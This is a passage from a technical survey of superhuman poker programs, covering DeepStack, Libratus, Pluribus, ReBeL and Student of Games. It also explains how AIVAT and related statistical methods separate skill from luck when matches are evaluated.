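Unsafe solving gave the best strategy in the small game and by far the worst in the large one, so a designer who can't measure exploitability can't tell which result to expect. Safe solving reduced exploitability at least fourfold in all three games.

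### How DeepStack re-solves at every decision

DeepStack applies the safe method each time it has to act, without a blueprint. Moravčík and colleagues call this continual re-solving. Between decisions, DeepStack keeps only its own range and a counterfactual value for each hand the opponent might hold, which limits how much the opponent can expect to win with that hand.

1. At the start, give every possible hand equal probability in the program's own range. For each hand the opponent could hold, store the value of being dealt it.
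2. When it is the program's turn, solve the game from the current situation. With each hand, the opponent may either play on or take the stored value, as in the coin game.
3. Choose an action at random with the probabilities in the solution, then discard the solution.
4. Update the program's range with Bayes' rule. Replace the opponent's values with those that the solution gave for the chosen action.
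5. When a public card appears, replace the opponent's values with those that the last solution gave for that card. Remove hands that are no longer possible from the program's range.
6. When the opponent acts, change nothing.

Because of the last step, DeepStack doesn't need to translate bets. If the opponent bets an unusual amount, DeepStack starts its next solution from the real pot. It also doesn't need to know how likely the opponent was to make that bet with each hand.

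Solving to the end of the hand is possible only late in the hand. Before the flop and on the flop, DeepStack stops at the end of the current betting round and uses a neural network to estimate the value of what follows. The network takes the pot, the public cards and both players' ranges, and returns a value for every hand that either player could hold, whereas a chess program's evaluation is one number for a position. Each iteration of CFR changes the ranges, so DeepStack has to run the network again every time.

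It also considers only folding, calling, two or three bet sizes, and going all-in. This reduces each problem to about 10⁷ decision points, which a single consumer graphics card can solve in under five seconds.

Moravčík and colleagues prove that if the network's errors are below ε and each solution uses T iterations, exploitability is less than k₁ε + k₂/√T, where the constants k₁ and k₂ depend on the game. The proof doesn't cover DeepStack as it played, because leaving out bet sizes breaks one of the proof's conditions. When DeepStack acts first in a round, it also requires the opponent, with probability 0.9, to play on with a hand drawn from an estimated range. This speeds up the solution but loses the guarantee if the estimate is wrong.

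The researchers trained the network for the turn on ten million randomly generated situations, which took 175 core-years to solve. They then used that network to solve a million flop situations and trained a second network on the results, which took half a year on one graphics processor.

### DeepStack against 33 professionals

The International Federation of Poker helped recruit 33 professionals from 17 countries. Each had four weeks, between 7 November and 12 December 2016, to play 3,000 hands online against DeepStack. DeepStack won 492 ± 220 mbb/hand over 44,852 hands. The estimated margin was 486 ± 40 using AIVAT, an estimator that corrects for luck (both ranges are 95% intervals). DeepStack took an average of 3 seconds per action and the professionals took 15, although some were playing several games at once.

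Only 11 players finished their 3,000 hands, and they lost an average of 394 mbb/hand. DeepStack's lead was statistically significant against all but Martin Sturc, whose estimated loss was 70 ± 119. Phil Laak, who had played Polaris in 2007, lost 212 ± 143. In the individual results, the 22 players who stopped early lost about 740 mbb/hand, nearly as much as if they had folded every hand.

Only the top three finishers received prizes, of 5,000, 2,500 and 1,250 Canadian dollars. Most players therefore had little reason to persist, and a player who was already far behind could gain nothing by playing carefully.

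A larger objection concerned the strength of DeepStack's opponents. Tuomas Sandholm, who built Libratus with Noam Brown, told Financial Advisor that Libratus had faced better players, and Michael Bowling of the DeepStack team agreed. In an online question session, *Science AMA Series*, Sandholm and Brown (2017) also complained that nobody had published results for DeepStack against earlier programs. They said the DeepStack team had refused a match with Baby Tartanian8, the winner of the 2016 computer competition.

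### Libratus: a blueprint, a solver and overnight repairs

Libratus instead computes a blueprint strategy for the whole game in advance, follows it in the first two betting rounds, and recomputes its strategy from the turn onwards.

The blueprint treats every hand separately before the flop and on the flop. After that it groups hands coarsely, putting the 2.4 billion card combinations on the river into 1.25 million groups. Libratus uses the resulting coarse strategies only to estimate what each of the opponent's hands is worth when a subgame begins. Its version of Monte Carlo CFR usually skips actions whose regret is very negative, which made the computation about three times as fast.

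On the turn, Libratus solves the rest of the hand without grouping any cards. If the opponent later makes a bet that isn't in its current plan, Libratus solves a new subgame that includes the exact bet. In this calculation, the opponent can either enter the subgame or take what the same hand could have earned from the best bet already in the plan, so choosing an unexpected size should not help the opponent. Brown and Sandholm call this nested subgame solving. They tested it in a small poker game where the program's plan lacked one of three bet sizes. The best rule for translating the missing bet into a planned size left the program exploitable by 1,465 mbb/hand, while nested safe solving reduced this to 119.

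Earlier safe methods used cautious upper limits for the values of the opponent's hands and did worse in matches than unsafe solving. Libratus uses the blueprint's estimates instead. If every estimate is within Δ of the true value, the resulting strategy is at most 2Δ more exploitable than the best strategy that differs from the blueprint only in the subgames. Libratus also uses unsafe solving once, when it first reaches the turn, because unsafe solving often works well there and needs less preparation. Its play in the match, like DeepStack's, was therefore not entirely safe.

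In the first two rounds, Libratus still rounded unexpected bets to a nearby size, so professionals could look for sizes it handled badly. Each night, a third part of the program chose three of the opponents' first-round bet sizes, favouring those that were common and far from any size in the blueprint, and computed proper responses to them. It used the humans' bets only to decide where to add detail to the blueprint. According to Sandholm and Brown, the program never looked at its opponents' cards, even when they were revealed.

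Recomputing improved Libratus's results against Baby Tartanian8. The blueprint alone lost by 8 ± 15 mbb/hand. It won by 18 ± 21 mbb/hand when the researchers removed its least likely actions. With nested solving, Libratus won by 63 ± 28 mbb/hand.

### Libratus against four specialists

From 11 to 30 January 2017, Libratus played 120,000 hands against four specialists in heads-up no-limit, Jason Les, Dong Kim, Daniel McAulay and Jimmy Chou, at a casino in Pittsburgh. It finished $1,766,250 ahead at blinds of $50 and $100, or 147 mbb/hand with a standard error of 39. Between equal players, luck would produce a difference this large about once in 5,000 matches. This calculation treats the hands as independent, which Brown and Sandholm admit is only roughly true, because both sides adapted during the match.

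Each player was guaranteed $20,000. They shared another $120,000 according to how much better each did than the worst of the four, so every player except the one in last place earned more by losing less. Brown says in Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros* that the players studied and planned together throughout. Sandholm says there that they became more aggressive early in the hand, probably to avoid the later rounds, where the program was strongest.

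Libratus finished ahead of all four players, but its lead over Kim was only 29 mbb/hand, with a standard error of 78. Although the match is strong evidence that Libratus was better than the team, it is only weak evidence that Libratus was better than the team's best member.

Bowling questioned whether people play at their best after nearly a month without a break. Each professional had to play 1,500 hands a day, starting before 11 a.m. and often finishing after 10 p.m. Les complained that the program's slow play made the days longer. The rules gave the players one advantage. They could use the program's thinking time as a clue to its cards, but the program could not use theirs.

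DeepStack's margin was three times that of Libratus, but much of the difference came from the opponents. The six best of the 11 players who finished their matches against DeepStack lost an average of 154 mbb/hand, almost exactly what the specialists lost to Libratus. This doesn't show that the programs were equally good, because counting only the players who did best makes DeepStack look weaker than it was, and the two programs never played each other.

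Libratus used far more computing power than DeepStack. Carnegie Mellon University reports that Libratus took about 15 million core-hours, or 1,700 core-years, to prepare and used 1,400 processor cores during play. DeepStack took about a tenth as much processor time to prepare, plus half a year on a graphics processor, and it played on a desktop graphics card.

### Pluribus and six-player tables

Brown and Sandholm's next program, Pluribus, played six-player no-limit hold'em. It kept the blueprint and the search during play, but where the search stops, each player now chooses among several versions of the blueprint for the rest of the hand, so the program can't rely on its opponents continuing in one fixed way. With more than two players, an equilibrium strategy is no longer guaranteed to at least break even. *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) therefore bases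 its claim that Pluribus was stronger than top professionals on match results. Discover's *An AI Bot Just Beat Poker Pros In Six-Player Texas Hold’em* reports that in one test, Pluribus played 10,000 hands over 12 days against five professionals and won 48 mbb/hand. In another format, one professional faced five copies of the program.

Pluribus also needed little computing power. Its blueprint took eight days to compute on a 64-core server and used 12,400 core-hours, about 1/1,200 of the figure for Libratus. Pluribus ran on 28 cores during play. In Scientific American's *Humans Fold*, Brown called six-player poker "the final milestone" and said that the researchers would now "close the books on poker".

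### ReBeL and public beliefs

A year later, Brown and other researchers at Facebook returned to the two-player game with ReBeL, a program that needs much less knowledge of poker. ReBeL turns a game with hidden cards into one without them.

Brown and colleagues explain the idea with a game in which each of two players receives one card from a 52-card deck and may fold, call or raise. In a modified version, the players can't see their own cards, but a referee can. On each turn, a player announces the probability of taking each action with each card they might hold. The referee then picks an action at random, using the probabilities announced for the player's actual card. Both players can then use Bayes' rule to work out how likely each player is to hold each card.

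In this version, both players have the same information. Each situation, which Brown and colleagues call a public belief state, consists of the public information and 104 probabilities, one for each card each player might hold. A move consists of 156 probabilities, one for each action with each card. If both players know each other's strategies, this version is strategically identical to the original game. Unlike an ordinary poker situation, each public belief state has a definite value under optimal play, so a program can learn these values by playing against itself, as AlphaZero did in chess and Go.

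ReBeL's training repeats four steps until the hand ends:

1. Start from the current public belief state and build the game to the end of the betting round.
2. Solve it with CFR, using a neural network to estimate the values at the end of the round.
3. Save the values that CFR computes for the starting situation as a training example for the network.
4. Pick one CFR iteration at random and follow its strategy to the end of the round, with one player acting at random a quarter of the time. Continue from the ranges that result.

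The main difference from DeepStack is the choice of training situations. DeepStack learned from randomly generated ranges, which Brown and colleagues compare to learning Go from stones placed at random on the board. On a reduced game that starts on the turn, their self-play network reached an exploitability equivalent to about 125 iterations of CFR on the full game, while a network trained on random ranges learned nothing useful. DeepStack avoided this failure by grouping hands and generating more realistic ranges.

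During play, ReBeL has no access to the opponent's strategy and so can't compute the true ranges. Instead, it repeats the random choice from step 4. In the modified rock-paper-scissors game, CFR might end with a first-player strategy of 40.01% rock and 39.99% paper. A second player who took those figures as fact would always choose paper, which an opponent could beat with scissors. ReBeL responds to the first player's strategy from a random CFR iteration. Its responses vary from game to game and average out to an equilibrium strategy, so the opponent can't exploit any one of them without knowing which iteration was picked. This makes the search safe without the extra choice that resolving gives the opponent.

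ReBeL doesn't group hands and considers at most about nine actions at a time, adding the opponent's exact bet when necessary. It never took more than five seconds to make a decision, but generating games for training used up to 128 machines with eight graphics processors each.

The researchers tested ReBeL over 7,500 hands against Dong Kim, who had done best of the four players against Libratus, and it won 165 mbb/hand. The table compares ReBeL's results with those of other programs that search, in mbb/hand with one standard error. Modicum, an earlier program by Brown, Sandholm and Brandon Amos, introduced the search method used in Pluribus. Student of Games came after ReBeL.

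| Program | Against Slumbot | Against Baby Tartanian8 | Against professionals |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepStack | – | – | 486 ± 20 (33 players) |
| Libratus | – | 63 ± 14 | 147 ± 39 (4 specialists) |
| Modicum | 11 ± 5 | 6 ± 3 | – |
| ReBeL | 45 ± 5 | 9 ± 4 | 165 ± 69 (Kim only) |
| Student of Games | 7 ± 2 | – | – |

ReBeL's result against Kim is 2.4 standard errors above zero, so ReBeL was probably the better player, but the evidence that it was superhuman comes from that one opponent. The results also don't establish whether ReBeL was stronger than Libratus. ReBeL's lead over Kim was 136 mbb/hand larger than Libratus's, but the standard error of that difference is about 104, and Libratus did much better against Baby Tartanian8.

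The researchers released ReBeL's code for liar's dice but not for poker. The long retraining that earlier programs needed for new stack sizes limited their use for cheating, but ReBeL can compute a strategy for any stacks and bets in seconds.

ReBeL's method is hard to use in games with much more hidden information, because its network needs a probability for every private situation a player could be in. Hold'em has 1,326 possible private hands per player, a manageable number, but in some forms of chess with hidden pieces the number is far too large. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025) presents a search method without this requirement and reports superhuman play in Fog of War chess, where players see only part of the board. *Look-ahead Reasoning with a Learned Model in Imperfect Information Games* (2025) is about search in which the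 program learns a model of the game.

### One algorithm for poker, chess and Go

*Student of Games* (Schmid, Moravčík and colleagues, 2021) extended this line of work to a single algorithm that plays games with and without hidden information. DeepStack and ReBeL search to a set depth, which suits poker's short betting rounds, but a strong chess program has to follow promising lines much further than others. Student of Games therefore alternates between running CFR on the part of the game it has already built and simulating play to decide where to add new situations. A neural network estimates the values at the edges of that part and suggests which actions to explore.

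Like DeepStack, Student of Games uses safe re-solving with stored values for the opponent's hands. This lets it train with short searches and then search for longer in a real game, a practical advantage over ReBeL, whose guarantee requires the same search in play as in training. In Leduc poker, where the researchers could calculate exploitability, both more training and more search reduced it.

At no-limit hold'em, the program beat the 2019 version of Slumbot by 7 ± 3 mbb/hand (95% interval) over 3.1 million hands. A version of LBR that could only fold or call lost 434 mbb/hand to the program, close to the 428 it lost to DeepStack. The program considered only four or five actions at each decision, and its bet sizes varied randomly during training.

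In chess, it beat the program Stockfish running on four processor threads with one second per move. It was clearly weaker than AlphaZero, which it beat in only 2 of 400 games of Go. Schmid and colleagues suspect that CFR is less efficient than AlphaZero's search when nothing is hidden. In Scotland Yard, a board game in which detectives chase a player whose location is mostly secret, the system won 55% of games against the best earlier program, which ran ten million simulations per move.

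Student of Games is therefore more general than ReBeL, but it beat Slumbot by a smaller margin, which does not suggest that it is better at poker. More specialized work also continued. Schmid and colleagues mention Supremus, a refinement of DeepStack whose changes made a large difference against human experts.

### Do simpler learning methods do as well?

All of these programs use CFR, and the search makes them complicated. Many other successes in reinforcement learning have come from policy-gradient methods, which train a neural network to output action probabilities and directly adjust them to favour actions that earned more. Researchers had largely dismissed these methods for games with hidden information because plain self-play can cycle between strategies. In rock-paper-scissors, if one player mostly chooses rock, the other learns to play paper, the first then learns to play scissors,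 and neither settles on a mix of the three.

Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, suspected that earlier studies had tuned these methods badly. Their starting point was magnetic mirror descent, a policy-gradient method from 2023 that had performed about as well as CFR on small games. At each step, it chooses the new strategy π that maximizes

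E[q(a)] − α·KL(π, ρ) − (1/η)·KL(π, πₜ)

The first term is the expected value of the player's action. KL measures how far one strategy is from another, so the second term keeps π close to a reference strategy ρ, often the uniform one, and the third keeps it close to the current strategy πₜ. The constants α and η set the strength of these two terms. Common methods such as PPO (proximal policy optimization) also reward randomness and limit the size of each change to the strategy. Rudolph and colleagues therefore expected these methods to work too, if they rewarded randomness more than is usual in single-player problems.

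They compared three policy-gradient methods (magnetic mirror descent, PPO and a variant of PPO) with four methods designed for hidden information, including one derived from CFR. The comparison covered 350 combinations of settings in about 7,000 training runs and used more than 345,000 processor hours. None of the four did better than the policy-gradient methods.

The comparison is unusually sound because it measures exact exploitability. Earlier studies had mostly used either tiny games such as Leduc poker or matches between programs, which can mislead when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The five games were liar's dice with two five-sided dice per player, versions of tic-tac-toe and 3×3 hex in which players can't see each other's moves, and a variant of each board game. None of them is poker, and they have millions of information sets, while the standard no-limit poker game has about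 10¹⁶¹.

The study also compared only methods that learn without searching during play, so it doesn't show that policy gradients can replace the search in DeepStack or ReBeL. Schmid and colleagues argue that methods without search depend entirely on training, because the network can't correct its errors through further computation during a hand.

The theory has also become more favourable. *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2024) contains the first proof that a policy-gradient method in self-play has best-iterate convergence to a regularized equilibrium, which is an equilibrium of a slightly altered game where the players' payoffs also depend on a term that keeps their strategies smooth.

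### Newer and cheaper programs

The most direct test of policy gradients in full no-limit hold'em is a program by Kubíček and colleagues, which roughly matched Slumbot after only four days of training. It doesn't group hands or search during play. The researchers call Slumbot the strongest available program that doesn't recompute its strategy during the hand. ReBeL had beaten Slumbot by 45 mbb/hand, though it used far more hardware and may have played a different version.

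*PokerSkill* (2026) gives a language model written poker rules, with no training or solver, and reports results against a strong benchmark program that are within the range of solver-based systems. Researchers have also begun to combine policy gradients with subgame solving, and Kubíček and colleagues note that their training method could be combined with subgame solving as well.

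## Telling skill from luck in a match

Most match results for these programs come with a margin of error that is often as large as the lead. In no-limit poker, a player can lose the whole stack in one hand, while a strong player's advantage is a small fraction of a big blind per hand. An evaluator can either run enough hands for the luck to average out or subtract some of the luck from each hand's result.

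### How many hands a result needs

If results vary from hand to hand with a standard deviation of s, the average over n independent hands has a standard error of s/√n. By the usual 95% standard, an average win of d per hand is significant when it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, which takes

n = (1.96 · s/d)²

hands. Burch, Schmid and colleagues (2017), in *AIVAT*, measured s over a million hands of no-limit hold'em in which a program played itself with stacks of 100 big blinds. The standard deviation was 25.96 chips with a big blind of 2 chips, or about 13 bb per hand. For the 5 bb/100 that a professional aims for, d is 0.05 bb and n is about 259,000. For an edge of 50 bb/100, roughly DeepStack's margin over its 33 professionals, n is about 2,600.

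These numbers are optimistic, because a player whose true edge is exactly 5 bb/100 would still fail the test about half the time after 259,000 hands. An 80% chance of passing requires about twice as many hands, or 529,000 for the small edge and 5,300 for the large one. Deeper stacks also make results more variable. DeepStack's match used stacks of 200 big blinds, and its margin of error implies a standard deviation of about 24 bb per hand.

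Four professionals each playing 1,500 hands a day, as in the Libratus match, would need 43 days to play 259,000 hands. *PokerSkill* puts the cost of running a leading language model at $70 to $300 per 1,000 hands, so that many hands would cost $18,000 to $78,000.

Halving the skill gap between two players quadruples the number of hands needed to tell which is better. Billings and Kan warned in *A Tool for the Direct Assessment of Poker Decisions* that evaluation would therefore get harder as programs improved and became closer in skill.

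### The Claudico match

From 24 April to 8 May 2015, Claudico played four of the best heads-up specialists, Doug Polk, Dong Kim, Bjorn Li and Jason Les, at a casino in Pittsburgh. Each human played 20,000 hands. Ganzfried reports that the humans finished 732,713 chips ahead, or 9.16 bb/100. This win rate is nearly twice a professional's target, but it was significant at the 90% level and not at 95%. With a standard deviation of 13 bb per hand, the 95% margin of error after 80,000 hands is 9.0 bb/100, almost equal to the lead.

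Ganzfried considered the result a relatively decisive win for the humans. The university's press release, *Poker Pros Rake in More Chips Than Carnegie Mellon's Artificial Intelligence Program* (PR Newswire), called it "a statistical tie", and Tuomas Sandholm, who led the Claudico team, insisted in *Artificial intelligence bot vs. the poker pros* (Los Angeles Times, 2015) that it was a draw. Calling it a tie or a draw is misleading, because a lead that narrowly fails a significance test is not evidence that the players are equal. The result was compatible with anything from no difference to a human advantage of 18 bb/100 or more, and the most likely explanation was that the humans were better.

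The match is even weaker evidence about the individual players. Over 20,000 hands, the standard error of a player's win rate is about 9 bb/100, or 184,000 chips in total. Polk won 213,000 chips and Les lost 80,000, but luck could easily account for the difference.

### What duplicate deals remove

Like the Polaris matches, the Claudico match used duplicate deals, in which two partners in separate rooms play opposite sides of the same cards. The organizers paired Polk with Les and Kim with Li. In Ganzfried's example, one human has a pair of aces against the program's kings and wins $5,000. In the other room, the program has the aces and wins $10,000 from the human's partner, who has the kings. The first result alone suggests that the human played better, but the two together favour the program.

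The Annual Computer Poker Competition used duplicate deals from its first year. In the format Littman and Zinkevich describe in *The 2006 AAAI Computer Poker Competition*, two programs played 1,000 hands of limit hold'em, then replayed the same cards with the seats reversed. The organizers reset the programs after each match so that they couldn't remember the cards. In one of the two events, each pair of programs played 20 of these double matches, or 40,000 hands.

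At that event, the Alberta group's Hyperborean beat a program called BluffBot by 51 mbb/hand, with a standard error of 17. If limit hands have a standard deviation of 5 bb, as Bowling and colleagues assumed for Cepheus, the average over 40,000 independent hands would have a standard error of 25 mbb/hand. Duplicate deals thus reduced the standard error about as much as doubling the number of hands would have.

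Match results may not rank the players consistently, even when luck has little effect on them. In the same event, BluffBot beat Monash BPP by 527 mbb/hand, Monash BPP beat Teddy by 1,168, and Teddy beat BluffBot by 190. All three margins were more than six standard errors. Teddy finished last overall, although it had beaten the program that came second.

The competition ended in 2018. Its strict limits on computing no longer suited programs that calculate their strategy during play, according to *GTO Wizard Benchmark*.

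Duplicate deals still leave a lot of luck in the result. Billings and Kan point out that the two hands stop being comparable as soon as the players act differently. Suppose a human folds a flush draw on the flop, while the program calls a large bet with the same cards in the other room. The turn and river then decide a large pot in one room and nothing in the other. Duplicate deals also don't cancel the luck of a player's own random choices, such as choosing to bluff when the opponent happens to have a strong hand. One person can't play both sides of a deal, because they would recognize the cards, so each human needs a partner and the result measures the pair.

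### Subtracting the luck of the cards

Billings and Kan had also tried judging decisions directly. Their first tool compared each action with the best one for a player who could see every card. In their example, Alfred holds an ace and a king, and Betty holds a seven and a six. Before the river, the board is king, five, three, ten, so Alfred has a pair of kings and Betty has nothing. The river is a four, giving Betty a straight. Alfred bets, Betty raises, Alfred calls, and Betty wins 11 big blinds. The tool counted Alfred's last bet as a mistake, although almost any good player would have made it.

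A companion tool instead measured how much each card changed the players' shares of the pot. Before the river, the pot was 14 bb and Betty needed a four to win. Four of the 44 unseen cards were fours, so her share was 14 × 4/44 = 1.3 bb. The river raised it to 14 bb, a gain of 12.7 bb. Subtracting that gain from her 11 bb win leaves a loss of 1.7 bb.

Statisticians call such a correction a control variate. If L is a measure of luck with a known average, the evaluator can replace the result X with

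X − (L − average of L)

without changing the long-run average of the results. The corrected results vary less if X and L tend to rise and fall together closely enough. At best, with L scaled optimally, the variance shrinks by a factor of 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between X and L. Cutting the standard deviation to a third requires a correlation of about 0.94.

Billings and Kan's final tool, DIVAT, compared both players with a fixed pattern of sensible betting. Martin Zinkevich and colleagues later proved that it was unbiased, meaning its long-run average matches the chips won. In 2009, Martha White and Michael Bowling generalized it as MIVAT, which accepts any value function (a rule for estimating what a situation is worth). For each card dealt, MIVAT adds to the result the average estimate over all the cards that could have come, minus the estimate for the card that did.

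### How AIVAT works

Unlike MIVAT, AIVAT (the action-informed value assessment tool) also corrects for the luck in a player's own choices if the evaluator knows at least one player's strategy.

AIVAT first replaces the actual result with an average over every hand the known player might have held, weighted by how likely that player was to play each one this way. This works because the opponent can't see those cards and, given the public actions and their own hand, would have acted the same way whatever the known player held. AIVAT then corrects for the luck in each card and in each of the known player's actions. It can treat those actions as chance events because the evaluator knows their probabilities, such as how often a program bluffs.

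For a finished hand z, the estimate is

AIVAT(z) = Σ_{z′∈W} π(z′)·v(z′) / Σ_{z′∈W} π(z′) + Σ_H k_H(z)

W contains the endings that differ from z only in the known player's private cards, and v is the payoff. The weight π is the part of the reach probability that comes from the cards and the known player's actions. Each H is a group of states, again differing only in the known player's cards, at which a card is about to come or the known player is about to act. If the hand passed through H and the card or action there was o, the correction is

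k_H(z) = Σₐ Σ_{h∈H} π(h·a)·u(h·a) / Σ_{h∈H} π(h) − Σ_{h∈H} π(h·o)·u(h·o) / Σ_{h∈H} π(h·o)

where h·a is the state after a card or action a in state h, and u is the value function. The correction is the average guess before the event minus the guess after it.

### One hand, step by step

Kuhn poker is small enough to show every term. Suppose a program acts second and follows its equilibrium strategy. The opponent passes with a queen, the program bluffs with a jack, the opponent calls, and the program loses 2 chips.

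1. Average over the program's cards. Against a queen, it could have held a jack or a king. It bets every king but only a third of its jacks, so this bet comes from a jack with probability 1/4 and from a king with probability 3/4. The jack loses 2 chips and the king wins 2, for an average of +1.
2. Correct for the program's choice. Across both cards, it bets with probability (1/3 + 1)/2 = 2/3. Betting is worth +1 on average. Passing is worth −1, because the program passes only with jacks. The average before the choice is 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3, so the correction is 1/3 − 1 = −2/3.
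3. Correct for the opponent's card. The program can expect +1 chip against a jack, +1/3 against a queen and −7/6 against a king, which average 1/18. The correction is 1/18 − 1/3 = −5/18.

The estimate is 1 − 2/3 − 5/18 = 1/18 of a chip, which is what the second player wins on average at equilibrium. It would have been the same if the opponent had folded, but it changes when the opponent makes a mistake. For example, an opponent who calls a bet with a jack loses 2 chips instead of the 1 lost by folding, so the program's estimate for that hand rises to 1 + 1/18 chips.

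When both players follow an equilibrium and the first player never opens with a bet, the chips won have a standard deviation of 1.18 per hand. Detecting the second player's advantage would take about 1,700 hands by counting chips, but only one hand with AIVAT, because the values it uses are exact here.

With wrong values, the estimate varies more, but its average stays correct. Suppose the value function assigns +5 instead of +1 to a bet in step 2. The average before the choice becomes 3, so the correction is −2 after a bet and +4 after a pass. The program bets twice as often as it passes, so the corrections still average zero. The same is true of every card and every choice by the known player, because the evaluator knows their true odds. The opponent's strategy affects how often play reaches a decision but not those odds. The evaluator therefore doesn't need to know the opponent's strategy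 to use AIVAT, and a player can't raise their expected score by playing to suit the estimator.

### How many hands AIVAT saves

Burch and colleagues compared four estimators on their million hands. For the value function, they used a crude solution of no-limit hold'em with only 8 million information sets. The last column shows the results of the sample-size formula for their figures.

| Estimator | Standard deviation per hand | Hands needed for an edge of 5 bb/100 |
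|---|---|---|
| Chips won | 13.0 bb | 259,000 |
| MIVAT | 10.6 bb | 174,000 |
| MIVAT, averaged over one player's possible hands | 8.0 bb | 99,000 |
| AIVAT with one known strategy | 4.0 bb | 25,000 |

AIVAT cut the standard deviation to slightly less than a third, so a match needs about a tenth as many hands to give an equally precise result. The reduction was nearly the same when a program played a much stronger one.

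How much the corrections reduce the standard deviation depends on which strategies the evaluator knows. In an experiment in Leduc poker, an equilibrium program played an opponent that called or raised at random. The standard deviation was 5.76 chips without any correction and 4.41 with corrections for the cards alone. Knowing the random player's strategy reduced it to 2.98, and knowing the equilibrium program's strategy reduced it to 1.44. Knowing both gave 1.78, slightly worse than knowing only the equilibrium program's, probably because the value function assumed that both players followed an equilibrium. When the equilibrium program played itself and the values were almost exact, knowing one player's strategy was enough to remove 99.8% of the standard deviation.

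In a longer version of *AIVAT*, Burch, Schmid and colleagues (2018) applied the method to DeepStack's match against professionals, using DeepStack's own neural networks as the value function. They report that it cut the standard deviation by 85%, equivalent to playing 44 times as many hands. The published margins, ±220 mbb/hand without AIVAT and ±40 with it, imply a factor closer to 30.

The correction made the biggest difference to individual results. In chips, three of the 11 professionals who finished were ahead of DeepStack, and its lead was statistically significant against only four. After the correction, its lead was significant against ten. Dmitry Lesnoy won 87 mbb/hand in chips, but the corrected estimate was a loss of 411 mbb/hand.

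DeepStack also played 28 short tournaments, each lasting until one player had all the chips. It won 14 and lost 14, which gives a win probability of 0.5 ± 0.2. AIVAT, using each player's share of the chips as the value function, estimated the probability at 0.59 ± 0.018.

Like LBR, AIVAT requires action probabilities that a human can't provide, but it needs them for only one player. When a language model plays the GTO Wizard program, for example, the evaluator uses the program's strategy. In one run of 5,000 hands, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 won 29 bb/100 in chips. Averaging over the program's possible hands reduced this to 5.5 bb/100. Subtracting 9.6 for lucky cards and 13.8 for luck in the program's actions left a loss of 17.8 bb/100.

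Published figures for the saving on this platform vary widely. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* gives a factor of 10, and *PokerSkill* gives about 30. In *AV-AIVAT*, Li, Chen and Huang (2026) measured factors from 24 to 86, with a median of 54, in 15 runs with language models. The factor depends on how the two players play and how well the value function fits them, so an evaluator can't assume that a figure from one match applies to another.

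### A value function fitted to the results

By AIVAT's estimate, which corrects for luck, Pluribus won 48 mbb/hand against five professionals, with a standard error of 25. In chips, it lost 70 mbb/hand, with a standard error of 88. Because the correction can change a result this much, the evaluators' choice of value function is important.

AIVAT is provably unbiased for any value function that doesn't depend on the cards and actions it is correcting for. An evaluator who chooses the function after the match can rate whatever happened as unlucky for a player, and that player's corrections will then tend to be positive.

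In *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, Kim and Sandholm (2026) tested how far this can go using the 10,000 published hands from the Pluribus experiment. They could correct only for the luck of the cards because Pluribus's action probabilities are not public. They gave a separate adjustable value to each situation that arose or could have arisen with different cards, then tuned these values on the same hands they were evaluating.

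Researchers first minimized the variation in the results. All 14 players, including Pluribus, then appeared to win more than 2,000 mbb/hand, with standard errors between 25 and 113. They can't all have won, because poker is a zero-sum game.

They then tuned the values to reach a chosen conclusion by raising or lowering a player's t-statistic, which is the average result divided by its standard error. A t-statistic of about 2 is normally enough for significance. For each player, they produced one value function that made the player appear to be a winner and another that made the same player appear to be a loser. Pluribus's t-statistic was 93 with the first function and −95 with the second. All 28 results had p-values below 10⁻⁶³.

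Kim and Sandholm conclude that evaluators should fix the value function before seeing the data. They know of no published use of AIVAT that broke this rule, and they say that the original Pluribus result was correct. But readers can't tell from a win rate and its margin of error whether an evaluator followed the rule. They also need to know which value function the evaluator used and when it was chosen.

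### Giving uncertain hands less weight

Kim and Sandholm also propose a way to reduce the number of hands needed. Some value functions give an uncertainty for each guess, which carries over to the estimate for the whole hand. The evaluator weights each hand by 1 divided by the variance of its estimate, rather than counting all hands equally.

They tested this on the Pluribus hands, splitting the data into ten parts and evaluating each with a value function trained on the other nine. Pluribus's estimated loss was 25 mbb/hand with equal weights (standard error 99) and 22 with the new weights (standard error 75). The new weights therefore need 43% fewer hands to reach the same precision.

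That saving is relative to the equally weighted correction, which had made the results noisier than the chip counts alone. The chip counts had a standard error of 88. The weighted method needs about 27% fewer hands than counting chips.

Weighting can also introduce bias. If a player wins most in large pots, and the value function is least certain about large pots, weighting counts the player's best hands too little. Kim and Sandholm estimated the bias at only 3 mbb/hand in their main test. But with two other kinds of value function, weighting moved Pluribus's result from −80 to about 0, and the estimated bias was 80, larger than the standard error of 74. They argue that the bias should be zero for all three kinds, which is hard to reconcile with that estimate. The method therefore seems safer for comparing results with and without weights than for deciding a close match.

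### Stopping when the result looks good

An evaluator can also get a false result by choosing when to stop the match. Crowe (2015) reports in *Human Pros Dominating Poker AI* that the humans led Claudico by 626,892 chips after 42,100 hands, when a lead of about 600,000 counted as significant. Other coverage put the lead at only 458,000 about halfway through the match. If Crowe's figure is right, the organizers could have stopped there and announced a significant human win, although the result of the full match was not significant.

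An ordinary 95% test gives a false positive one time in twenty if the evaluator checks the result once, but more often if the evaluator checks after every hand. Li and colleagues simulated 2,000 matches between equal players by drawing AIVAT results from the language-model runs and shifting their average to zero. The simulated evaluator checked after every hand from the 30th to the 5,000th and stopped at the first significant result. It wrongly found a difference in 61% of the matches, typically after about 59 hands.

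Their remedy is a confidence sequence, a series of intervals, one after each hand. With 95% probability, all of them contain the true win rate, so the evaluator can stop at any time. They also no longer require the value function to be fixed before the match. The evaluator can update it using earlier hands, as long as it is fixed before each new hand so that no hand influences its own correction. In Leduc poker, when the initial value function assumed the wrong opponent, this updating recovered 77% to 79% of the improvement that exact values would have given.

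One of the two kinds of confidence sequence they tested relies on an approximation that improves as the number of hands grows. To reach a margin of ±1 bb per hand, it needed a median of 74 times as many hands with raw chips as with AIVAT. That margin equals ±100 bb/100, which is larger than the loss from folding every hand, so this result doesn't show how many hands a close match would take. In the simulation, the same method detected a true edge of 10 bb/100 within 5,000 hands in 81% of matches. It also wrongly found a difference in 10.4% of the matches between equal players, twice the intended rate.

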